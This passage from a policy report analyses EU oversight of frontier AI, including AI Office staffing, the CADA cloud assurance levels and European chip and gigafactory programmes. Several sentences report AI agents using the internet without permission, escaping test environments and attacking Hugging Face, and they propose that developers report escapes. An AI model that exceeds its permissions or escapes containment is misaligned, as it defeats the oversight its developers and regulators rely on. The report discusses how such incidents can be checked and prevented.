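A reporting duty also depends on the developer noticing the problem and admitting it. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may be more useful, because OpenAI's own staff saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. An employee who thought managers were ignoring such an incident could now report it directly to the AI Office.

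### About 40 people on AI safety

The AI Office needs staff to use its enforcement powers. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen, in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, said the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit. Most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, a Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures of 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in safety and 34 in regulation and compliance.

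This small group has to read the developers' replies, judge incident reports, test models and prepare cases that some of the world's richest companies will contest in court. Christoph cites a report by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

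The AI Office can get outside help from the Scientific Panel, whose vice-chair, Nick Moës, is the lead author of the supply-chain study. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and it can hire independent experts to evaluate models. The procedural rules require the Commission to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. This is a reasonable precaution, but many of the people who know frontier models best have recently worked for the companies or been paid to test their models. Christoph already considers the pool of qualified evaluators very thin.

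Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its staff on the few developers with the most capable models. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic follow that approach. Forty specialists can question two or three companies closely, but they probably cannot check all the answers. In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and other groups object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example about test results and how much computing a company uses. Until it does, the AI Office will rely mainly on what developers choose to tell it, though it can threaten to fine them if it later finds that they lied.

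### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, the amending law that took effect in late July, did not postpone enforcement of the AI Act's rules for frontier models. Christoph found in May that the draft left the powers in Articles 91 to 93 intact, and the amended text keeps the same maximum fines. The law has a reputation for weakening the Act because it postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The first of those duties now apply from December 2027.

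The Omnibus may still have weakened enforcement by giving the AI Office more to do. The office now supervises AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose developer also built the underlying model, as well as AI in very large online platforms. Unless the office gets the extra posts, staff may have to take time from frontier safety to deal with complaints about chatbots.

### Threats from Washington

There is little evidence so far that American pressure has changed how the Commission applies the AI Act. In July the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The AI Office still sent its first requests the following month, and it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn.

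The Commission has not yet formally found that an American company broke the AI Act. Such a finding would be a much larger provocation than sending questions. The Commission has also been asking Washington for guaranteed access to chips and models while preparing cases against American companies. If the investigations are delayed past January, observers will suspect a political reason, but a staff shortage or a weak legal position could explain the delay equally well.

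### Punishing a supplier that Europe needs

The Commission's strongest sanction is to order a model off the European market. That threat is credible for a toy or a car because shoppers can buy another. But withdrawing the best American models would cut European hospitals and companies off from them, as Washington did in June. Everyone involved knows this, so the developers can discount the threat. Withdrawal would also not stop agents from escaping during tests in California.

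Fines are a more credible threat, because the company pays and customers keep their model. A developer could respond by releasing new models late in Europe or not at all, but it would lose revenue and leave the market to its rivals. A joint boycott looks unlikely because the American companies compete fiercely, as OpenAI's offer to Brussels during the wait for Mythos showed. Binding commitments might be better still. A commitment to isolate test environments properly, with outside inspection, would protect people in Europe more than a payment to the EU budget would.

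Regulation lets the Commission inspect and influence models that it could never have built, but it cannot keep them running. Europe's dependence on these models also limits how hard the Commission can press their developers. A second supplier, or an open-weight model ready to run on European computers, would help with both problems, because the Commission could then credibly threaten to withdraw a dangerous model. The fallback would only have to be good enough for essential services to manage during a ban of a few months.

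## The European Technological Sovereignty Package

The AI Act does not address supply risk. The Commission's main answer to that risk is the European Technological Sovereignty Package of 3 June 2026, which would change what European governments buy, where companies build data centres and how many chips Europe makes. The package's central law sets detailed conditions for the company that hosts an AI service but hardly any for the model it uses, so it would only partly protect governments against another order like the one in June.

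The Commission wrote the package before the incidents that now support it. It began consulting on the central law in October 2024 and sent the final impact assessment to its internal review board on 30 April 2026. Washington cut off Fable 5 in June, nine days after the package came out, and the Hugging Face break-in followed in July. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* credits the cutoff with making sovereignty more prominent than any policy paper could have. The cutoff supports the Commission's reasoning, since the Commission had already warned that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors could disrupt service provision". The break-in supports it much less, because the Commission based its case on dependence and did not argue that American models were unsafe.

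### What the package contains

The package has four parts, two of them proposed laws. The most important for AI is the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), or CADA. It would set sovereignty rules for public purchases, support European AI research and speed up the building of data centres.

The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Each country where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone", in which permits take no more than 12 months. This may not help much in places like Frankfurt and Dublin, where the grid connection takes far longer than the permit, though the Commission wants countries to consider grid capacity when they choose the zones. The zones would also be open to American companies, so data centre capacity in Europe could triple without Europe controlling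 much more of it.

The second proposed law, Chips Act 2.0, would support the design and manufacture of advanced chips. According to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026), it would limit permit procedures for chip projects to 12 months, set research challenges for AI chips and create "Demand Accelerators" to connect European chipmakers with industrial buyers. The last measure matters because a new factory needs customers as well as subsidies.

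The Open Source Strategy aims to replace some proprietary software with programs whose code anyone can inspect and adapt. It targets 30 million active users of open-source collaboration tools by 2030. CADA would support the strategy only weakly, by having governments "encourage" public bodies to use open-source components. It would also require a public body that chooses to release its software to list it in a common catalogue. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a law-firm analysis from Inside Global Tech, describes this provision as a stronger duty to share software written for public bodies.

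The fourth part, a roadmap for energy, envisages agreements between data centre operators, energy companies and public authorities, as well as a pan-European AI model to help manage power grids. The European Commission's *Strengthening Europe's tech sovereignty* (2026) promises "sovereign and secure" models for the sector. A grid operator would need both, because a model that nobody abroad can switch off could still make a dangerous mistake.

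### Four levels of sovereignty

CADA would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contain the criteria, and each level adds to the one below:

| Level | Who can provide the service | Main conditions | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any company with a legal seat in the EU, including a foreign-owned one | Computers and customer data stay in the EU unless the public body asks otherwise | The provider's own declaration |
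| 2 | A foreign-owned company only if its owner cannot read the data or interrupt the service | Staff and technical support are in the EU; customers' data does not train foreign AI | Independent audit, reviewed every year |
| 3 | A company under EU control, or one from an approved country | Staff are EU citizens | Independent audit, reviewed every year |
| 4 | A company under EU control | No foreign control over how the software develops; the highest security certificate | Independent audit, reviewed every year |

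Level 1 also requires a foreign-owned provider to guarantee that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. A government that learns of such flaws early could use them for spying. The condition could raise an awkward question for Anthropic, which promised Washington in June that it would report serious jailbreaks quickly. A jailbreak is probably not a software flaw in the proposal's sense, but the text does not make this clear.

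The annex exempts hardware at every level, so a level 4 service could run entirely on Nvidia chips. This contradicts Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, which reports that the top tier would in effect require hardware made in the EU. The exemption is realistic, because a European hardware requirement would leave level 4 with few or no AI services. It also means even the highest level would not protect a provider that needs more American chips.

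Software gets no such exemption at level 4. The provider would have to show that no foreign organisation can materially influence how a component develops or who repairs its security flaws. Under a strict reading, this could be hard to show even for Linux, since many of its maintainers work for American companies. A provider could reply that it has the code and can maintain its own version, but it would need enough skilled staff to make that credible.

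### Which purchases need which level

Almost every public body that buys cloud services would need at least level 1. National governments would then assess which public activities help to preserve "public order", taking into account how sensitive the data is and what would happen if the service stopped. These activities would need level 2, 3 or 4. They could be in fields such as health care, energy, transport, policing or defence.

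The Commission expects most public services would not need the highest levels. Grosswald, citing the Financial Times, puts the most critical tier at about 1% of the public procurement market. If the Commission thought a government had set an inappropriate level, it could specify another. A public body whose current service fell short would have up to 12 months to move.

A buyer could ignore the levels if no recognised service met its needs, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. These exceptions would prevent a hospital from going without a service it needs. But they would also apply at levels 3 and 4, so a ministry that wanted to keep its American supplier might argue that every European alternative was inadequate.

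The rules would bind only public buyers. A public hospital would have to follow them, while a private clinic could choose whether to assess its suppliers. The Commission could later make such assessments compulsory for private companies in critical sectors.

The Commission has already tried scoring suppliers for sovereignty. In April 2026 it awarded four providers a €180 million contract for cloud services to EU institutions. It had to publish clarifications after questions about how it had applied its criteria, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system*. National authorities would face many more such questions under CADA.

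### How a foreign provider could qualify

An American company could reach level 1 by setting up a European subsidiary and keeping its computers and customers' data in the EU. Level 2 is much harder, because the subsidiary would have to be unable "legally, technically and operationally" to obey a foreign order to hand over data or degrade the service. A company that stores files might manage this if its customers held the encryption keys and European staff ran the machines. A developer of frontier models would have to give its subsidiary a copy of the weights and give up any ability to stop the subsidiary from using them. Few developers would agree to that, since the weights are their most valuable property.

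The only way for a foreign-controlled provider to reach level 3 is for the Commission to approve its home country. The country would have to meet all of these conditions:

- The EU recognises its protection of personal data as adequate.
- It cannot make a provider give up non-personal data in ways that conflict with EU law.
- It cannot compel a provider to disrupt a service, or to apply sanctions that EU or national law does not accept.
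- It does not hold back state-of-the-art technology.
- It keeps its cloud market and its public tenders open to European companies.

The United States would find it very hard to meet these conditions. The June order showed that Washington can make a company withdraw its best technology, and American law also lets the authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. The EU's decision on American data protection covers only companies that have joined a certification scheme, and the Commission would have to take that limit into account.

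The Commission discussed its options with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which look like more natural candidates. But even they have sanctions laws, and most governments can order a company to stop a service in an emergency. If the Commission applied the conditions literally, it might approve nobody. It will therefore have to judge which foreign powers are acceptable, which is bound to be partly a political decision.

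European companies can also use American software at level 3, and joint ventures between European and foreign companies may qualify under the annexes. The provider needs an audit of the security-relevant foreign components, protection against remote interference and a plan for replacing the software if its supplier fails or a foreign government restricts it. This is a sensible compromise because it prepares for a loss of supply without requiring Europe to write all its own software.

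### A ministry buys an AI assistant

Suppose a labour ministry wants an AI assistant to summarise benefit claims and draft replies. It first has to decide where the assistant will run. The four levels apply if the ministry buys a hosted assistant, which is a cloud service, but not if it installs an open-weight model on its own computers.

The national risk assessment then determines the minimum level. One government might consider benefit payments essential to public order and require level 3, while another might accept level 1. Inside Global Tech expects such differences to be a problem, although the Commission would supply a common method.

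When the ministry compares the offers, it runs into the proposal's biggest gap. CADA treats the delivery of a hosted AI system as a cloud service, but Recital 10 excludes "the AI system itself and its underlying model". On a plain reading, the offers would compare like this:

| Offer | Likely highest level | After an order like the one in June |
|---|---|---|
| American model, hosted in the EU by its developer | 1 | Stops |
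| European model on an American company's cloud | 1, possibly 2 | Continues unless the order covers the cloud |
| American model, licensed to a European cloud company | 3 or 4 | Probably stops, since the host would otherwise defy US law |
| Chinese open-weight model on a European company's cloud | 3 or 4 | Continues |
| European model on a European company's cloud | 3 or 4 | Continues |

The three offers from European cloud companies can reach the same level, although one depends on a model that the US government could withdraw. A European host that only forwarded requests to the American developer's servers would be rated lower, because the developer would then count as a subcontractor under foreign control. But if the host runs a licensed copy of the model, the levels do not reflect the remaining dependence on the United States.

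The required replacement plans might close part of this gap. Auditors of services at level 2 and above would check that each important piece of foreign software has an alternative and that the switch has been tested. The plans may not have to include the model, because the annexes cover "software", which EU law defines as computer code, and a model consists mostly of numbers. Parliament and the Council could remove the doubt by requiring every hosted AI service at these levels to have a second model that the provider has already tested. This would have been useful on 12 June, and it would cost far less than building a frontier model.

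Finally, the ministry has to choose between the offers that meet its level. For innovative cloud services and AI systems, it would have to give some points for "Union added value", which includes the use of European software, models and hardware. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 and says the criterion should be "ancillary and not decisive". It could still decide a close contest. If an American offer earned 92 of the other 105 points and a European offer earned 84, the European offer would win by 99 to 92 if it alone received the 15 points.

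### Support for frontier AI, with few safety conditions

CADA would also let the Commission select "frontier AI priority projects". A project would need at least three member states to pool computing time and other resources. The EU would then at least match the states' computing time, as long as its share of the public supercomputers had enough time available. The Commission mentions cybersecurity as a priority, so one of these projects might become the European counterpart to Mythos.

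CADA defines frontier AI as models that "approach, reach or exceed the current state of the art". The Commission estimates that developing such models would cost hundreds of billions of euros. Spare time on public computers would help researchers test new designs, but it would not pay for a series of leading models or the people who build them.

The annex on research aims lists advanced reasoning, the ability to act as an agent and more efficient designs. Neither the aims nor the selection criteria mention evaluation for dangerous abilities, protection of the weights or isolation of test environments. Elsewhere, one explanatory passage says frontier AI should fit the EU's "safety standards", and another calls for better ways to test agents to "minimise unintended autonomous behaviour". The Commission published the second passage five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but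 it sets a goal for research and would not bind a frontier project.

The Commission could reply that the AI Act already deals with safety and that repeating its duties would only add paperwork. That argument holds for models on the market but is weaker for internal tests, which the Act may exempt. Governments that lend a project their supercomputers could close that gap by contract, requiring the developer to isolate its agents, report escapes and admit inspectors before the model goes on sale. People have no reason to believe that a model is safer because it is European, but such conditions would give them one.

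CADA does nothing to secure access to American models, and it does not require anyone to keep copies of open-weight ones. Countries would have to consider using several cloud providers. Doing so would protect them if one provider failed, but not if they lost access to an American model that all the providers relied on.

### Where the money would come from

Most of the investment in the package is not public spending. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €200 billion for data centres until 2036 and an additional €120 billion for chips. Cloud services, AI and the planned gigafactories would share €100 billion, and open source would receive €2 billion over seven years. Open Future describes these figures as mostly "mobilisation targets", meaning investment that the Commission hopes public money will help to attract. Jones Day describes the €2 billion for open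 source, which is less than half a percent of the total, as a commitment.

The public money would come mainly from a proposed European Competitiveness Fund in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which still has to be agreed. The Commission has not divided the headline figures into public and private money, so the public share is not yet known. CADA itself would need little public money, as the Commission estimates that 25 staff could run it, 15 of whom it already employs.

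Private investors will put in the rest only if they expect a return. Data centres can probably attract them, since demand is growing and the largest American cloud companies already have customers in Europe. But some of the €200 billion may then pay for American-owned sites, which would count towards the capacity target and do little for sovereignty. European chip factories and frontier models are riskier investments and will probably need a larger share of public money.

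The open-source budget looks small beside the problem the strategy describes. According to Inside Global Tech, the strategy estimates that the EU spends €264 billion a year on proprietary American IT products and services. The new funding is less than €300 million a year, about 0.1% of that. Open-source projects can do a lot with small sums, but governments would also have to move part of their ordinary IT spending to open source.

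### Too protectionist or too weak

Inside Global Tech warns that cloud companies would not know which level they need until governments finish their assessments, and that public bodies might put off moving to the cloud in the meantime. Levels 2 to 4 could also cost more because providers have to pay for audits. The Commission accepts that public authorities and companies would face new costs, but it expects faster purchasing and cheaper IT systems to offset them. That is plausible in the long run if more suppliers compete, but in the first years a ministry that has to leave its current provider would probably pay more.

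Bitkom's *Cloud AI Development Act* takes a middle position. The association, which represents Germany's digital industry, welcomes the proposal but wants the levels to reflect the sensitivity of each use and the framework to stay open to trusted partners. Whether it stays open to them depends mostly on how the Commission applies its conditions for approving foreign countries.

Other companies want stricter rules. Eurosmart (2026), an association of digital security firms, wants to make the assessments compulsory for organisations in highly critical sectors, which would then use services at level 3 or 4. Its members could gain from a larger market for certified products, but its argument has merit, because a power cut does the same damage whether the grid operator is public or private. However, requiring level 3 across whole sectors would go too far, because the software an energy company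 uses to schedule staff holidays does not need the same protection as its control room. Stricter levels would also achieve little for AI if they do not cover the model.

The American government has also objected, and Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, called his critique of the European approach "The Digital Sovereignty Trap". American companies have a reasonable complaint about levels 3 and 4, which exclude them because of who controls them, however good their security is. The Commission argues that foreign control is itself the risk, since a government can use it for spying or coercion, and relies on an exception in world trade rules that lets countries restrict public purchases to protect public order.

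After June, that justification is hard to dismiss for a police database or a hospital's emergency systems. It is weaker for the added-value points, which reward a bidder for buying European parts even when the service has no bearing on public order. These points are industrial policy, and it would be better to defend them as such. European buyers could also be left without an adequate service if a government demands level 3 for a task that only a much better American model can do. The exceptions allow them to avoid this, but only if officials are willing to admit that the European service is not good enough.

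### A law for the end of the decade

The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* notes that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, decide on an equal footing, so CADA cannot become law until both agree on a text. The Council asked for common criteria for sovereign cloud services in December 2025, so it already supports the basic idea. Inside Global Tech expects the levels to be one of the main points of dispute.

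Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) still described the act as a proposal in August. Jones Day wrote in June that 18 to 24 months would not be unusual for a package of this size, which would put adoption between December 2027 and June 2028. Most of CADA would apply a year later, when the first risk assessments would also be due. With another 12 months to change suppliers, some ministries would not have to finish moving until 2030. No current law prevents them from installing and testing a second model long before then.

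## What European cloud and computing programmes have delivered

The Cloud and AI Development Act would build on programmes that European governments have run since 2019. Those programmes have given Europe good research computers and attracted a lot of investment in chip factories, but Europe has far less computing power than the leading American AI companies. The gigafactories, which matter most for frontier AI, are still at the bidding stage.

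| Programme | Stated goal | Money promised | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia-X (2019) | Link European cloud providers through common rules | Mostly members' own money, plus German grants for pilots | Standards, labels and some industry data networks |
| First Chips Act (2023) | 20% of the world's cutting-edge chip production by 2030 | At least €86 billion, public and private | Research lines and 11 approved factory projects, most still being built in late 2025 |
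| AI Factories (2024) | More than double the EU's public supercomputing capacity | €1.5 billion for the first seven | 19 selected sites, some of them running |
| AI gigafactories (2025) | Sites large enough to train frontier models | €20 billion at first, now €30 billion | No site chosen |

### Gaia-X

Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, presented Gaia-X in October 2019, and France joined the next year. Its founders wanted to link existing European cloud providers through common technical rules, so that a customer could store data with one company, run software at another and leave either without much trouble. They did not plan to build one big cloud company, although newspapers often called Gaia-X Europe's answer to Amazon's cloud.

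The project soon drifted from that aim. The association behind it admitted Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and Huawei as members, although it reserved its board seats for companies based in Europe. Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, left in 2021 and complained that Gaia-X was reinforcing the status quo. By then much of the work had moved to "data spaces", in which companies from one industry share data without giving it all to a single platform.

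The most useful result is probably Catena-X, a network that BMW, Mercedes-Benz, SAP and others set up on Gaia-X principles. Carmakers and their suppliers use it for tasks such as tracing faulty parts and adding up the emissions from making a component. Gaia-X also developed labels that grade cloud services partly by how well they resist foreign access to data. The Commission uses the same idea in its four assurance levels.

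These programmes have not changed which companies dominate Europe's cloud market. European providers' share has stopped falling but is still about 15%. Gaia-X never set a target for that share. Common rules make it easier for customers to leave Amazon, but they still need a good enough provider to move to.

### The first Chips Act

The Chips Act, in force since September 2023, set a target for the EU to make 20% of the world's cutting-edge and sustainable chips, measured by value, by 2030. The European Court of Auditors concluded in *The EU’s strategy for microchips* (2025) that the EU was very unlikely to meet this target, citing the Commission's own forecast of 11.7%.

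The target was flawed from the start. The Commission said it wanted to double a 10% share, but that figure was the revenue of EU-based companies across the whole chip industry. In 2020 the EU could not make chips below 22 nanometres (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips), while factories in Taiwan and South Korea were already making them at 5. Only two of the factory projects the Commission was tracking would have made chips below 5 nanometres, and their developer had put both on hold by the time of the audit.

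The Chips Act's funding was also too small for its goal of a 20% share of global chip production. The Commission announced at least €43 billion of public investment and expected companies to match it, for a total of about €86 billion. ASML had estimated in 2022 that Europe would need about €63 billion just to keep an 8% share and €251 billion to reach 20%. The Commission itself controlled only about €4.5 billion of the total, and member states and companies decided on nearly all the rest.

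The exact amount spent is unknown. The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had incomplete records and tracked expected investments partly through press releases. According to *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a paper by the electronics industry association AENEAS, the Chips Act helped mobilise more than €52 billion. Some of that investment would probably have happened anyway, a risk the auditors warned of because companies may start building before the Commission approves their subsidy.

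The newest official evidence is a little better. Lotito (2026), in *The European Chips Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission has approved state aid for 11 factory projects worth more than €32 billion. Annual investment in European chipmaking is about five times what it was before the Act. Modelling for the Commission suggests that the EU's manufacturing capacity will grow by 38% by 2030. But the rest of the world is expanding about as fast, so Europe's share of capacity would stay at around 8%. (The auditors' 11.7% is higher because it measures revenue across the industry, including design and equipment.)

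Most of the factories in these figures produced nothing during the evaluation, which ended in November 2025. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) calls this and other limits of the evaluation "rather marginal". Lotito disagrees, and he is right, because after two years nobody can tell whether a factory has reduced Europe's dependence on foreign chips.

The new factories may still help European industry. During the pandemic, carmakers ran short of ordinary chips, not cutting-edge ones, and European companies surveyed in 2022 mostly expected to need chips of 65 to 90 nanometres. Two supported projects, in Italy and Czechia, will make silicon-carbide chips, which manage electric power in cars and other machines. For AI, however, the Act has changed little. European data centre operators who want the best AI processors still have to buy American designs, made mostly in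 Taiwan.

### The AI Factories

An AI Factory is a public supercomputer with a team that helps companies and researchers use it for AI. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) runs the programme. The EU and participating countries use EuroHPC to buy supercomputers together.

EuroHPC chose the first seven sites for AI Factories in December 2024. TelecomTalk's *EU Selects Seven Sites for First AI Factories* put their cost at €1.5 billion, half of it from the EU. EUbusiness reported that they would more than double EuroHPC's computing capacity and start work in 2025 and 2026. Six more sites followed in early 2025, and EuroHPC JU (2025) announced the last six that October, with deployment planned for 2026.

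JUPITER in Germany is the fifth most powerful supercomputer in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The same ranking now includes LISA, an upgrade to the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. The ranking is a limited guide to AI capacity because it measures performance on scientific calculations and many private AI clusters do not take part.

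The programme has also been slower than some of its publicity suggests. In July, EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) listed the French supercomputer Alice Recoque among those "already deployed", but in November the organisation wrote that the machine would arrive in 2027. The July announcement describes the 19 factories as still being implemented, along with 13 smaller "antennas" that offer support.

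Small companies get this support free, which helps start-ups that can't afford to rent thousands of processors. EuroHPC's July announcement gives the number of sites and supercomputers, but not the number of companies that built something they could not have built otherwise. The AI Factories have come closer to their goal than the other programmes in this section, partly because the goal was modest. The EU already had years of experience buying supercomputers.

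### Two years of planning gigafactories

Von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for the gigafactories. By June, 76 groups had submitted non-binding expressions of interest in building at 60 sites in 16 countries. Together the groups expected to buy at least three million processors, according to BeBeez.

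EuroHPC first needed a new legal mandate, and the call for bids was repeatedly delayed. An earlier EuroHPC JU question-and-answer page gave the opening date as "February 2026 or later". The call opened on 30 July 2026, almost a year and a half after the announcement. It offers support for up to seven sites, to be built in two stages. Bids were originally due on 12 November, but EuroHPC extended the deadline for all bids to 3 December.

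Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the deadline extension came after no bids had been submitted. The lack of bids is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, since groups preparing billion-euro projects rarely submit three weeks early. National budgets were a more obvious problem. In November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gave bidders for the smaller sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures. Bidders for the larger sites now have until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). One bidder for the larger sites is a Spanish group that includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander and Telefónica.

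The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027. They would have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to start operating, so the first sites may not open until the second half of 2028.

Jan Kavalírek works on the bid of České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that is already building a large data centre near Prague. He told Sedlák, in *Sliby vs. realita*, that another unexpected delay did not look very professional. The planned public contribution has grown, at least on paper, from about €6.8 billion to as much as €10 billion, with another €20 billion expected from investors. The earlier figure is the public share of the original €20 billion plan, which Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* splits into 17% from the Commission, 17% from member states and 66% from industry. Sedlák writes that the Commission first wanted to invest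 €20 billion and ended up with €10 billion, but the original sum included private money.

Most of the planned EU funding for AI gigafactories is not yet certain. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists a maximum EU contribution of €500 million for each of the four smaller sites and €1 billion for each of the three larger ones, or €5 billion in all. National governments are supposed to match it. Only €1 billion of the EU's share belongs to the first stage, and Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, describes the same amount as committed. Most of the rest depends on the next EU budget.

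The Commission seems to have learned from the Chips Act, which Lotito reports concentrated on building factories and paid too little attention to who would buy their chips. Under the gigafactory plan, the EU and member states will pay by buying computing time, so each site will start with a customer. France, for example, has promised to order €100 million worth from a site on its territory for hospitals, researchers and public administration. Demand from private customers is less certain, since they can already rent processors from American cloud companies.

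### Seven sites against one American company

The number of AI processors is a crude measure of computing power, but it allows a direct comparison. Under the call, the four smaller sites would initially need at least 25,000 processors each and the three larger ones at least 40,000 each, for a total of 220,000. At full size, they would need at least 75,000 and 100,000 each, for a total of 600,000.

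| Computing capacity | AI processors |
|---|---|
| Europe's most powerful AI Factory today | About 25,000 |
| All seven gigafactories, first stage | At least 220,000 |
| All seven gigafactories, full size | At least 600,000 |
| OpenAI at the end of 2025, as its chief executive forecast that July | Well over 1,000,000 |

Even if everything goes to plan, all the gigafactories together might have fewer processors than OpenAI alone expected to have about three years before the first gigafactory opens. OpenAI has kept expanding since then.

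The comparison is slightly unfair to Europe because processors improve quickly, so 600,000 chips bought in 2028 or later should do more work than the same number from 2025. But it also makes Europe's position look stronger than it is, because OpenAI can direct its processors towards one goal, while the gigafactories will serve many companies, universities and public bodies in at least seven countries.

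Europe's existing machines are large enough for some serious work. A processor of JUPITER's generation can do about 10^15 operations a second in AI training, and a well-run project might achieve 40% of that. With 25,000 processors, this makes about 10^19 operations a second. At that speed, it would take around 12 days to reach 10^25 operations, the point at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk:

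10^25 ÷ 10^19 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

A single European supercomputer could train a very large model if its other users gave it up for a few weeks. But a frontier developer also needs to train many experimental models before the final training run, and it needs a great many processors to run the model for customers after its release. Europe's shortage is worst in these two uses. The gigafactories would help with both, but probably not enough for a developer trying to match OpenAI or Anthropic.

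### American chips in a sovereign data centre

EuroHPC calls the gigafactories "sovereign", yet nearly all of their AI processors will probably be American. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, reports that the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give the winning groups "seamless access" to hardware. Bidders may also buy from European companies. The Commission hopes this demand will eventually lead to European AI processors, but it gives no date for them.

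The site proposed in the Czech bid would combine European and American technology. According to Sedlák, České Radiokomunikace wants to use Bull servers assembled in Pardubice, with software written in Czechia and processors from Nvidia.

A site like this removes some important dependencies. The US government could not simply order the site's European operator to stop serving a hospital. The operator can also let inspectors in, keep customers' data away from American companies and run any model whose weights it has.

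But Europe needs replacement processors and software updates to keep a data centre running. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 16,000 Nvidia processors, faulty processors interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 processors would have around 6,000 such faults a year. Not every fault requires a new processor, but a site that could not get replacements would slowly lose computing capacity. The operator also needs Nvidia's software updates, some of which repair security flaws.

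The ageing of existing chips is a larger problem. If the US government stopped new sales, after a few years a European developer would need many more chips and much more electricity than its competitors to do the same work, and could not stay at the frontier.

A letter of intent does not protect Europe against that risk, because the manufacturers cannot promise what the US government will allow. Gigafactory operators could reduce the risk by keeping spare processors in stock, buying from more than one manufacturer and writing software that runs on different chips. These precautions cost money and would not make Europe self-sufficient, but they would give it time, which is mostly what a government needs after a sudden cut-off.

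### The case for patience

Defenders of these programmes can fairly say that critics are judging them too early. A chip factory takes four or five years to build, so one approved in 2025 may not produce anything until 2030. EuroHPC also needed years to deliver results. The EU created it in 2018, and seven years later it opened JUPITER, Europe's first supercomputer able to do a billion billion calculations a second.

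However, Europe has already spent a decade on one chip strategy, which the Commission launched in 2013 to reverse the decline in Europe's share of world production. The European Court of Auditors found that European capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but Europe's share still fell because other regions grew faster. Whether that was a failure depends on what the capacity is for. A carmaker that needs chips in a crisis benefits from a larger factory nearby, whatever Europe's share of the world market. Relative size matters much more to a company competing at the frontier of AI, because it has to keep up with its rivals.

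More time also helps only if officials learn from a programme's results. The auditors noted that the Commission drew up the Chips Act without fully analysing why the 2013 strategy had fallen short. Over the next two years, the best evidence that the programmes deserve more time would be new chip factories opening on schedule and finding buyers. For the gigafactories, it would be signed contracts, private investors paying their €20 billion, and companies renting computing time without a subsidy.

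Another defence is that using AI well matters more than owning the biggest computers. Von der Leyen made this case in September 2026, telling the European Parliament that Europe need not develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. In *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, Soares and Jahangir (2026) describe this as a major shift from her speech a year earlier, which called European AI essential for independence. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface partly agrees with the new position. She told Soares and Jahangir that Europe does not have to win the race for scale, but needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep its advantage in using AI.

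The adoption figures give the argument some support. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 13.5% of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2024 and 20% did in 2025. This fast growth happened without any gigafactories. But the figures do not show that companies became more productive or that the EU's programmes contributed to the growth.

A fairer test would compare companies that got time at an AI Factory with similar companies that applied and were turned down. If the first group developed better products or grew faster, the programme would deserve credit. Lotito notes that the Chips Act evaluation made no such comparison for the start-ups the EU financed. EuroHPC already handles the AI Factory applications, so it could start collecting this information now.

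The goals of adoption and sovereignty can also conflict. If every hospital in Europe started using Claude, adoption would rise sharply and so would supply risk. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Soares and Jahangir that the EU takes digital sovereignty more seriously than it did a year ago but has not effectively reduced its dependencies. The Commission could test whether that is changing by asking hospitals and other essential services to switch to their backup model for a day and publishing how many managed it.

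## How European AI models compare in capability and safety

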